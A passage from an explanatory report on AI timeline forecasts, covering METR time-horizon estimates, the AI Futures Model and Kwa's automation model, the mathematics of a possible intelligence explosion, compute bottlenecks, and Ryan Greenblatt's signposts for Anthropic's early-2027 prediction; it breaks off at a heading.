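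The problems were already visible below that limit. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but without the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that *AI 2027* also used. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

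METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its estimated horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks and so lengthens the horizon.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size shifts a forecast of AC by only one doubling, or three to seven months at the rates in the table. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it applies to every doubling. Over 15.5 doublings, the difference between doubling times of 89 and 131 days adds up to 1.8 years.

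Horizons also depend on the kind of work. A METR note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen. That is a lag of five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every 131 days.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would practically give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing steadily or starting to accelerate towards infinity. But METR released new results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that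 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters less for AC, which concerns only coding, than for automating research as a whole.

### Why the date moved by three to five years

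The AI Futures Project compared its new model with the time-horizon model from *AI 2027*, using the older superhuman coder (SC) milestone and setting Lifland's inputs to their medians. The old model gave January 2027 if the horizon grew superexponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. The project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

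| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year later |

The largest change corrected an assumption the authors hadn't noticed. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve at double the rate forever. But later improvements are harder to find, so the same research effort produces less progress. The bug in the old model's interpolation also contributed to this part of the difference.

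Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from new data, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected. Most of the rest came from changes in how they modelled research. Rethinking the model moved the forecast date by years in just eight months, which is a reason to expect that a future correction could do the same. Under the new model, SC had only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date.

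### Adjusting the result by hand

Lifland and Kokotajlo treated the output as one piece of evidence and published all-things-considered forecasts as well. Lifland's adjustment for AC was the larger.

| Lifland's forecast for AC, December 2025 | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | – | mid-2027 |
| Median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |

He gave two main reasons. First, the model probably contained mistakes and omissions nobody had found yet. He adjusted for this less than he had with the *AI 2027* model, because he and his colleagues had tested the new one more thoroughly. Second, the model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, but he thought companies might struggle to get enough good training data, especially if AI-generated data turned out to be an incomplete substitute.

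The adjustment lengthened the wait to the median by about a third and to the 90th percentile by nearly two thirds. It makes sense that the 90th percentile moved more, because an obstacle missing from the model could delay AC by decades, while AC cannot arrive before the present. It is less clear why unknown mistakes should move the median later, since they could just as well have made the model's forecast too late. Lifland's evidence was that the previous model's forecast had been too early, which is relevant but is only one case. By August 2026, his median was January 2030, earlier than both his adjusted date and the model's original output. That doesn't prove the adjustment was wrong, since he had learned more by then and AC still hadn't arrived.

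Kokotajlo felt that AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five, but he mostly deferred to the model. He knew that current AI learns little from experience after training and needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing. These limitations might take longer to overcome, but he wasn't sure an AI needed to overcome either one to automate research. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates.

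The published versions of the post differ on his median. In one, he moves the model's date for AC from 2029 to 2030, but in the version on the group's blog he leaves the median unchanged. A later update from the group gives his earlier median as late 2029, which fits the blog version. In both versions, he widens the distribution toward earlier and later dates, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there will still be no AGI in 2050.

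Lifland's tail was much heavier, with more than 6% on AC arriving after 2085, even though AC is an easier milestone than AGI. The two forecasters had built the same model and had access to the same evidence, so the difference came from their inputs and their judgement about what the model left out.

### One parameter, twenty-one years

Kwa published his alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, in February 2026. His main objection to the AI Futures Model was that changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date assumes a factor of 1, meaning that doublings never get easier. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this factor well.

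The size of the effect depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to exponential growth delayed AC only from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030. The factor matters most when the required horizon is long and the doublings are slow, because it then shortens many slow doublings.

Kwa proposed measuring how much AI speeds up researchers and forecasting from that instead. A reader replied that a wide range of dates isn't a flaw if the future is that uncertain, and that a precise model can make people overconfident. Kwa agreed that his own range was wider than his model's. But he didn't think modellers should widen a model's range just to match their overall view, because a mismatch usually means the model leaves something out, and they can decide whether it is worth adding.

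Kwa also argued that existing evidence counted against 2049. His argument relied on guesses that AI had automated 37.5% of research work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier. At that pace on his S-shaped curve, the share would pass 95% in about four years. He thought this implied a date before about 2045, even if extending the horizon did not get easier. One of the AI Futures Model's authors doubted that estimates of AI's help would narrow the forecast much, because there was so little evidence about its size or trend.

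### Kwa's equations

The model has two equations. The first describes how quickly algorithms improve:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $S'$ is its rate of change. $L$ is human labour, $C$ is computing power, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ control how much adding labour and computing power helps. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

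The second equation gives the automated share:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+\left(E_{50}/CS\right)^{v}}$$

The product $CS$ is effective compute, and $E_{50}$ is the amount at which AI automates half of all tasks. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%. The curve's steepness, $v$, determines how much more effective compute it takes to automate further tasks. Once AI has automated most tasks, each doubling of effective compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining work.

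The two equations form a feedback loop. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which automates more tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the algorithms improve faster. Kwa called his inputs educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
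| $1/v$ (slowness of automation) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| $\beta$ (how fast improvements get harder) | 0.3 to 1 |
| $\alpha+\zeta$ (total returns to labour and computing) | 0.8 to 1 |
| $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ (labour's part of those returns) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

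He used a triangular distribution for each range, with a single peak and a straight-line fall to zero at both ends. He drew each input independently. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032 according to the note's opening, or mid-2032 according to its list of results.

A hand calculation shows where this comes from. If 37.5% of tasks are automated at the start and $1/v$ is 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute must grow two-million-fold to reach 99% automation. At the January 2026 growth rate of 13-fold a year, this would take until autumn 2031. Slower growth in computing power and the increasing difficulty of research add more time than AI's help saves, so the date moves to around the end of 2032.

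Kwa found that $\beta$ and $v$ had the largest effects on the date. Labour's share of the returns mattered little, because both labour and computing power grow quickly in the model. He meant several assumptions to be conservative, such as leaving out superexponential growth in the time horizon and any separate improvement in research taste. However, he also assumed that computing power can make up for scarce labour without limit, which pushes the date earlier. Under this assumption, infinite computing power would produce infinite progress, which the AI Futures Model's median settings don't allow.

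### Amdahl's law

Kwa's term $L/(1-f)$ is a form of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If part of a job becomes almost instantaneous, the rest limits the total speed-up. When AI does half the work, people can spend all their time on the other half, so the same staff get through twice as much. At 99% automation, they spend all their time on the remaining 1% of tasks and get through 100 times as much.

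Research speeds up by a smaller factor, because the first equation raises labour to the power $\alpha$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.2$, near the middle of Kwa's range, and holds computing power constant.

| Share automated | Labour multiplier, $1/(1-f)$ | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4.0 |

Later evidence from Anthropic is compatible with a large gap between the speedup in employees' work and the speedup in AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news article on METR's investigation of the company, says that employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR estimated that the company's AI progress as a whole was only about 2 times as fast. Raising a labour multiplier of 12 to the power 0.2 gives 1.6. But METR considered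 the polls very weak evidence, so they can't confirm the exponent.

Most simulations in Kwa's note show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Growth in computing power contributes more to this increase than growth in labour. The forecast depends both on automation and on companies continuing to buy far more computers every year.

The law also shows why 99% automation is not the same as an AC or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). At 99%, everything the company gets done still depends on people. If their remaining tasks include choosing research directions, human judgement still limits progress. The AI Futures Model, however, allows full automation of coding. Its automation curve has a nominal upper limit of 105% of coding tasks, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute.

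### Whether bounded ranges can produce a long tail

The time until a milestone is the amount of progress remaining divided by the speed of progress. Suppose a milestone is 10 units of progress away and the speed is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 2 units a year. The wait is then between 5 and 20 years. If the speed is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the median wait is 10 years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 50 years and a 1% chance of waiting more than 500. Bounded inputs can therefore produce a long tail of waiting times if the speed can be close to zero.

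Even in the slowest case, Kwa's inputs have computing power growing at least 1.25-fold a year until 2058. Working through his equations year by year gives 99% automation around 2047 with every range at its slow end, and in autumn 2027 with every range at its fast end. The distribution is lopsided, since the latest date is about 14 years after the median and the earliest is 5 years before it. But it has no probability beyond the late 2040s, where Lifland's forecast had more than 10%.

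Drawing the inputs independently also makes late dates rarer. Kwa notes that slow automation alone moves the median date to 2036 only if $1/v$ exceeds 3.6, and that a $\beta$ of 0.9 alone gives 2034. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, $1/v$ is above 3.6 in about 10% of runs and $\beta$ is above 0.9 in about 4%. Both happen together in only 0.4% of runs, compared with 4% if every run with such a high $\beta$ also had slow automation.

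There are reasons to expect some connection between them. If AI research depends more on rare insights than forecasters think, algorithms would improve more slowly and AI would also take longer to automate the work. *AI 2027* included a similar correlation between the gaps in its second model. Kwa's ranges and his assumption of independence are reasonable for a quick estimate of the median, which was the main purpose of his model, written up in about 15 hours. They provide little information about the chance of a date after 2050. One AI Futures Model author called Kwa's model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040.

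### The claim about 2036

Kwa concluded from his experiments that any reasonable model would predict a SAR before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". He meant that progress would hit a wall if growth in computing power and human labour slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and AI companies ran out of new ways to turn resources into better performance. He considered this unlikely because companies had already found several such ways: larger training runs, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and using more computing power while a model answers.

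This is fairly well supported as a claim about medians. Kwa's own model and the AI Futures Model both gave dates in the early 2030s, though the AI Futures Model needed its superexponential assumption to do so with some sets of inputs. But a forecast of the whole distribution also has to include the probability of the exceptions, which the claim leaves out. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a wall or a deliberate slowdown, and a 95% chance of a SAR before 2036 otherwise, the futures without an exception contribute only 71 percentage points to the total probability of a SAR before 2036. How much of the other 25 points also falls before 2036 depends on how severe the interruption is, which Kwa's model doesn't estimate.

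Kwa's default inputs already include part of what he calls a wall, since the growth of human labour falls from 100% a year to 10% in 2029 and growth in computing power starts to slow. The exception therefore requires only a sharper slowdown and a lack of new ideas. METR's report on Anthropic, as described by Infobae, found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. METR said it was not confident in that conclusion, and those 12 months, counted from October 2026, end well before the period Kwa was concerned about.

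His model also doesn't allow automation to get harder as it advances, except at the steady pace built into the S-shaped curve. The tasks AI automated first may have been the ones with clear instructions and quick feedback. If the last few per cent of tasks depend mostly on judgement, the trend from 25% to 50% could be a poor guide to the trend from 90% to 99%, even if computing power and algorithms keep improving. Kwa identified the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasting the date, along with how to measure algorithmic progress.

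## How fast self-improvement would run after research is automated

Takeoff, the period from automated AI research to superintelligence, needs its own probability distribution, over durations instead of dates. Two forecasters can agree that AI will automate research in 2030 and disagree about whether superintelligence follows in months or in decades. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion might not follow, because later improvements may be harder to find or the AI may run short of something else it needs.

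*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Software could produce one sooner than hardware, because a company can use a better AI for research almost immediately, whereas new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The term "recursive self-improvement" is broader and less informative. According to METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth superexponential or needs no humans. So someone who thinks self-improvement has already begun may not expect an explosion.

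### The condition for acceleration

Lifland explained the feedback loop on the AXRP podcast in terms of research effort, which combines how many experiments a company can run with how well it chooses them (its "research taste"). Research effort adds to a stock of research. A larger stock makes software more efficient, so the same computing power produces a more capable AI. That AI has better research taste, which increases research effort.

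Progress accelerates if $m$, which measures how much the AI's research ability improves with better software, is greater than $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When software becomes ten times as efficient, research effort grows by a factor of $10^m$. To achieve that tenfold gain in efficiency, the company must multiply its stock of research by $10^\beta$.

The ratio $b$ expresses the same condition in terms of time. It is the length of each doubling of research speed divided by the length of the doubling before. Each doubling requires the stock of research to grow by a factor of $2^{\beta/m}$, so each takes $2^{\beta/m}$ times as much new research as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast, which gives

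$$b=\frac{2^{\beta/m}}{2}$$

With the AI Futures Model's median inputs in December 2025, $\beta$ was 0.315 and $m$ was 0.248. Each doubling needed 2.4 times as much research as the one before, but research was only twice as fast, so each doubling took 1.2 times as long ($b = 1.2$) and progress slowed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition from a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. Improvements compound if this number is above 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing whether the number is above 1. Likewise, a shorter first doubling shortens the whole takeoff but leaves $b$ unchanged.

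### From months to decades

Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 6 months and $b$ stays constant. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$6\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}\ \text{months}$$

If $b$ is 0.7, five doublings take 17 months, and the total time never exceeds 20 months, however many doublings follow. If $b$ is 1.2, five doublings take 45 months, and the total time grows without limit as doublings continue.

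| $b$ | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (million-fold) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 25 months | 39 months | 53 months | 60 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.1 | 37 months | 8 years | 29 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 13 years | 93 years | no limit |

Small differences in $b$ greatly change the forecast. Twenty doublings take about four years if $b$ is 0.9 and 29 years if it is 1.1. Symmetric uncertainty about $b$ also produces a long tail of slow takeoffs, because raising $b$ adds more time than lowering it by the same amount saves. Over ten doublings, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.8 saves 33 months, while raising it to 1.2 adds 96.

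Infinitely many doublings are unrealistic, since intelligence and software efficiency must have some limit. The longest durations in the table are also unrealistic, because they assume that the company never gets more computers. A company with a $b$ of 1.2 would wait less than 93 years if it could keep buying chips.

### Why research taste matters most

Coding alone probably can't sustain an explosion, because computing power and research taste would soon limit progress. Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour makes research about 15 times as fast in the AI Futures Model, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times. Better taste, by contrast, multiplies the value of every experiment, so a fivefold improvement gives a company five times as much research effort from the same computers.

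The estimate of $m$ is based on a survey about how much more the best researchers at AI companies get out of an experiment than the median researcher does, and on how quickly AI moved through the human range in other fields. The estimate of $\beta$ is based on the history of AI progress since the early 2010s.

According to the survey step, a researcher in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the median, chooses experiments 3.7 times as well as a median researcher. The model applies the same factor to each further three standard deviations, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as well. One commenter had no idea whether this assumption was true, and surveys can't check it because no human researcher is that good.

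*AI 2027* had used a cruder method. It guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research. If people would need three years and AI made research five times as fast, the step would take 0.6 years. Lifland considered the guesses about human research time the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask the question. The method implied a $b$ of about 0.7.

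The AI Futures Model's median of 1.2 means research taste alone usually doesn't produce an explosion. But doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as *AI 2027* had assumed.

Small revisions to the inputs can move the median across the threshold for an explosion. In August 2026, Lifland raised the gap between top and median researchers from 3.7-fold to 4-fold, and the rate at which AI's taste improves by about 10%, because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. If $\beta$ stays the same, these changes raise $m$ by 16% and lower $b$ from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo's estimate of the rate was another 30% higher, which with Lifland's other inputs would give a $b$ of about 0.9, meaning an explosion. Preliminary results from the same evaluation suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' taste on tasks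 with checkable answers, but the choice of a research direction for a whole company is much harder to check.

### Distributions over the length of takeoff

Lifland's published forecast in December 2025 was faster than the model's.

| Superintelligence arrives | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year of the automated coder (AC) | 26% | 30% |
| Within 3 years of AC | 43% | 60% |

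He had adjusted the model's output for the date of AC in the other direction. He still thought unknown mistakes were more likely to make a takeoff forecast too fast than too slow, but he gave more weight to what the model omitted. The model left out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips and with automating the wider economy. This help would take time to have an effect, so it mainly raises the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years when software alone cannot do it quickly. The model also left out the possibility that companies would switch to research that needs fewer experiments once they had abundant AI labour.

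Brendan Halstead handled these omissions differently in August 2026, when he forecast the time from AC to TED-AI. He gave each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. This removed many of the very slow takeoffs. He also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because an idealised model may miss some of the steps that real research must do one after another.

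Lifland told AXRP that his median time from AC to superintelligence was two years and his 80th percentile was probably ten years, or a little more. Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give figures like these. His median dates for AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median time between them was only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose AC takes 2, 5 or 20 years with equal probability, and the next step takes 0.5, 1 or 5 years with equal probability, regardless of when AC arrives. The median for the next step is 1 year, but the median of the nine possible totals is 7 years, which is 2 years after the median of 5 for AC. The medians for the two steps add up to less than the median total, as with the gaps in *AI 2027*.

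The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected a slower process. Their median answers were a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty. Both medians were the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A lognormal distribution through these two points has a median of 7.7 years. The survey's start and end milestones differ from Lifland's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both forecasts give substantial probability to takeoffs of a decade or more.

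### Whether an early date means a fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, simulations in which AI automates coding early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Of the simulations that reached the superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, 35% had a $b$ below the *AI 2027* value, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is partly because some inputs increase AI's effect on research both before and after SC. The modelers also assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly at research taste.

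Growth in computing power adds to the correlation. One of the authors tried three combinations of inputs that each delayed AC until about 2040, and takeoff took a little over four years each time, compared with 2.7 years for an earlier AC. He thought the main reason was that computing power would be growing more slowly by 2040.

Anyone who combines forecasts of dates and durations has to allow for correlation between them. Suppose AC has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and takeoff has a 30% chance of lasting less than a year. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 6%. If 60% of arrivals by that date lead to a takeoff that short, the chance is 12%.

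Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was real. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then. The first AI to automate research might also use that power inefficiently, leaving large gains for its successors. His argument depends on how much computing power exists when takeoff begins, while the model's slower late takeoffs seem to come mainly from how fast computing power is growing. Both effects could be real, and there is no data from a takeoff to show which is larger.

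The August 2026 version of the model made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the time needed to train a new AI with better software. Previously, a discovery in the model improved the AI immediately. Without training time, the tenth doubling in the example above takes only a week at a $b$ of 0.7. If every doubling requires at least a month of training, ten doublings take 22 months instead of 19. Each later doubling adds at least another month, so an infinite number of doublings can no longer happen in a finite time.

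### Estimates based on algorithmic progress

Research taste is hard to measure, so other researchers started from the efficiency of algorithms. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied mainly on trends in how much less computation AI needs to match earlier performance. Davidson and Houlden adjusted these trends upwards because better software also makes AI more capable with the same computation, and they expressed the gains as an equivalent number of extra AI workers. The AI Futures Project considered research taste a more natural unit.

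To estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits, Davidson and Houlden also interviewed people about how much more efficient than the brain an AI could become. One of the two later accepted that their range was much too narrow, and that a wider one would give more probability to the most dramatic explosions. In an accelerating takeoff, this limit affects the size of the explosion much more than its length. At a $b$ of 0.7, raising the limit from ten doublings to twenty lengthens the explosion by just over two weeks.

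Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimated that both roughly triple each year, which gives 1.
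- **Capability gained from better algorithms.** They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one scale. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- **Research effort gained from capability.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. They had almost no direct evidence for it.

The first two factors multiply to 6.5, so the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

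For comparison, they took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive at the end, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested. This is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, and the product of the three numbers is 0.56. If twice the research effort produces twice the progress at any given level of efficiency, this corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.7.

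The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers engineering rather than all research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If engineers were only 1.1 times as productive after the first eight points, the average gain per point over the last eight would have been just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

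The threshold is uncertain too. Another estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so 9% is enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them called the calibration in an earlier version "very loose".

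The result also describes companies that still employ human researchers, whereas the AI Futures Model's $b$ applies after AI has replaced them. A feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today could become strong enough once people no longer limit it. The calculation is therefore better evidence about whether an explosion has started than about whether automated research would cause one.

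### Computing power and other bottlenecks

The most common objection to a software explosion is that automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If every discovery requires a certain amount of experimentation, a million AI researchers sharing the same computers would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their findings were inconclusive.

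Training computation may also be a bottleneck. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries may therefore be useful only to a company that keeps making its training runs larger. In the most extreme case Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms eventually add nothing unless training computation grows.

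AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of two. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Or the loop might keep running but improve only a narrow set of skills. The loop depends on AI that is good at finding better algorithms, work that often gives quick, clear feedback. The same AI could remain poor at tasks where success is harder to verify. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could then appear years before TED-AI, even with research accelerating. However, that AI might discover a way to learn from much less data, which would help with everything else.

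Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that research can speed up even when computers are scarce. Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment, and a superhuman researcher might find ways to run the same experiment with less computation. Companies would also keep acquiring computers. Many of the AI Futures Model's simulations reached superintelligence quickly even though research taste alone could not sustain an explosion. The median simulation took five years to get from AC to superintelligence.

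More capable AI also brings in revenue that can pay for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could sustain an acceleration even if software feedback alone is too weak, though they expect it to work more slowly. Economic feedback also depends on building data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

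These replies make a complete halt less likely, but they don't establish how much a shortage of computing power would slow research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies the labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

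## Anthropic's early-2027 prediction and Ryan Greenblatt's yearly probabilities

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. That November, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of this at about 6%. In Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he defined Anthropic's prediction so that people could check it and described what they should see beforehand if it was right.

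### What Anthropic said

Anthropic's confidence varied between documents. In a blog post about its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan, the company wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might take much longer. In the recommendations themselves, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also predicted, without that hedge, that powerful AI would exist before the current administration ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took this last statement to imply a probability of perhaps 80%, and assumed that the early-2027 prediction meant about 50%.

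Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thought it at least 60% likely that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. This was his own estimate, and it was for an easier milestone and a later date than Anthropic's prediction.

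### A definition and a deadline

Amodei's powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system could do three things:

- advance AI with almost no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would;
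- do nearly all the scientific research and development that people at a given company can do remotely, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the United States.

Greenblatt would count Anthropic's prediction as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The prediction could come true without a company releasing the system. He placed powerful AI halfway between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the next milestone in *AI 2027*, an AI that can do any remote job.

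### The signs that should come first

Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt built a sequence of them from the scenario *AI 2027*. He judged that AI progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. Powerful AI arrives 27 months after that point in the scenario, but Anthropic's predicted date was only 17 months after October 2025. He therefore shortened each interval between milestones to about 60% of its original length.

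| By | Speed of research engineers | What AI can usually do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| October or November 2026 | – | Huge software projects whose results are easy to check |
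| December 2026 | – | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the row for March.

The signs appeared out of order. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin said the best AIs could often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Greenblatt halved METR's time horizons to estimate performance on real work inside AI companies, which gives 6 to 12 hours, or about one working day. The March sign therefore came roughly on time or a few months late. Nobody could properly check the June sign because METR's tasks were too short.

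The sign for October or November came partly true in the spring. By then Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. In tests that Greenblatt described for Redwood Research in April, AI agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on each of two projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years. One result nearly matched a complex commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative.

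The evidence about engineers' speed is contradictory. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey, which would satisfy the June sign, but Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if that were really true. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests a large gain. Lifland and colleagues attributed a factor of 1.7 to AI, and Greenblatt had guessed that engineers would need to work ten times as fast to speed up AI progress that much. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, and AI may have helped with parts of the research other than engineering.

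The December sign has not appeared. In November, METR still found the models weak at work that required judgement, and the AI Futures Project still placed the automated coder (AC) in the future.

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. In July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic put the share of its own code written by AI at 80%. This share is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's employees had reported working only 20% to 40% faster when, in Greenblatt's view, AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

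### Why 6%

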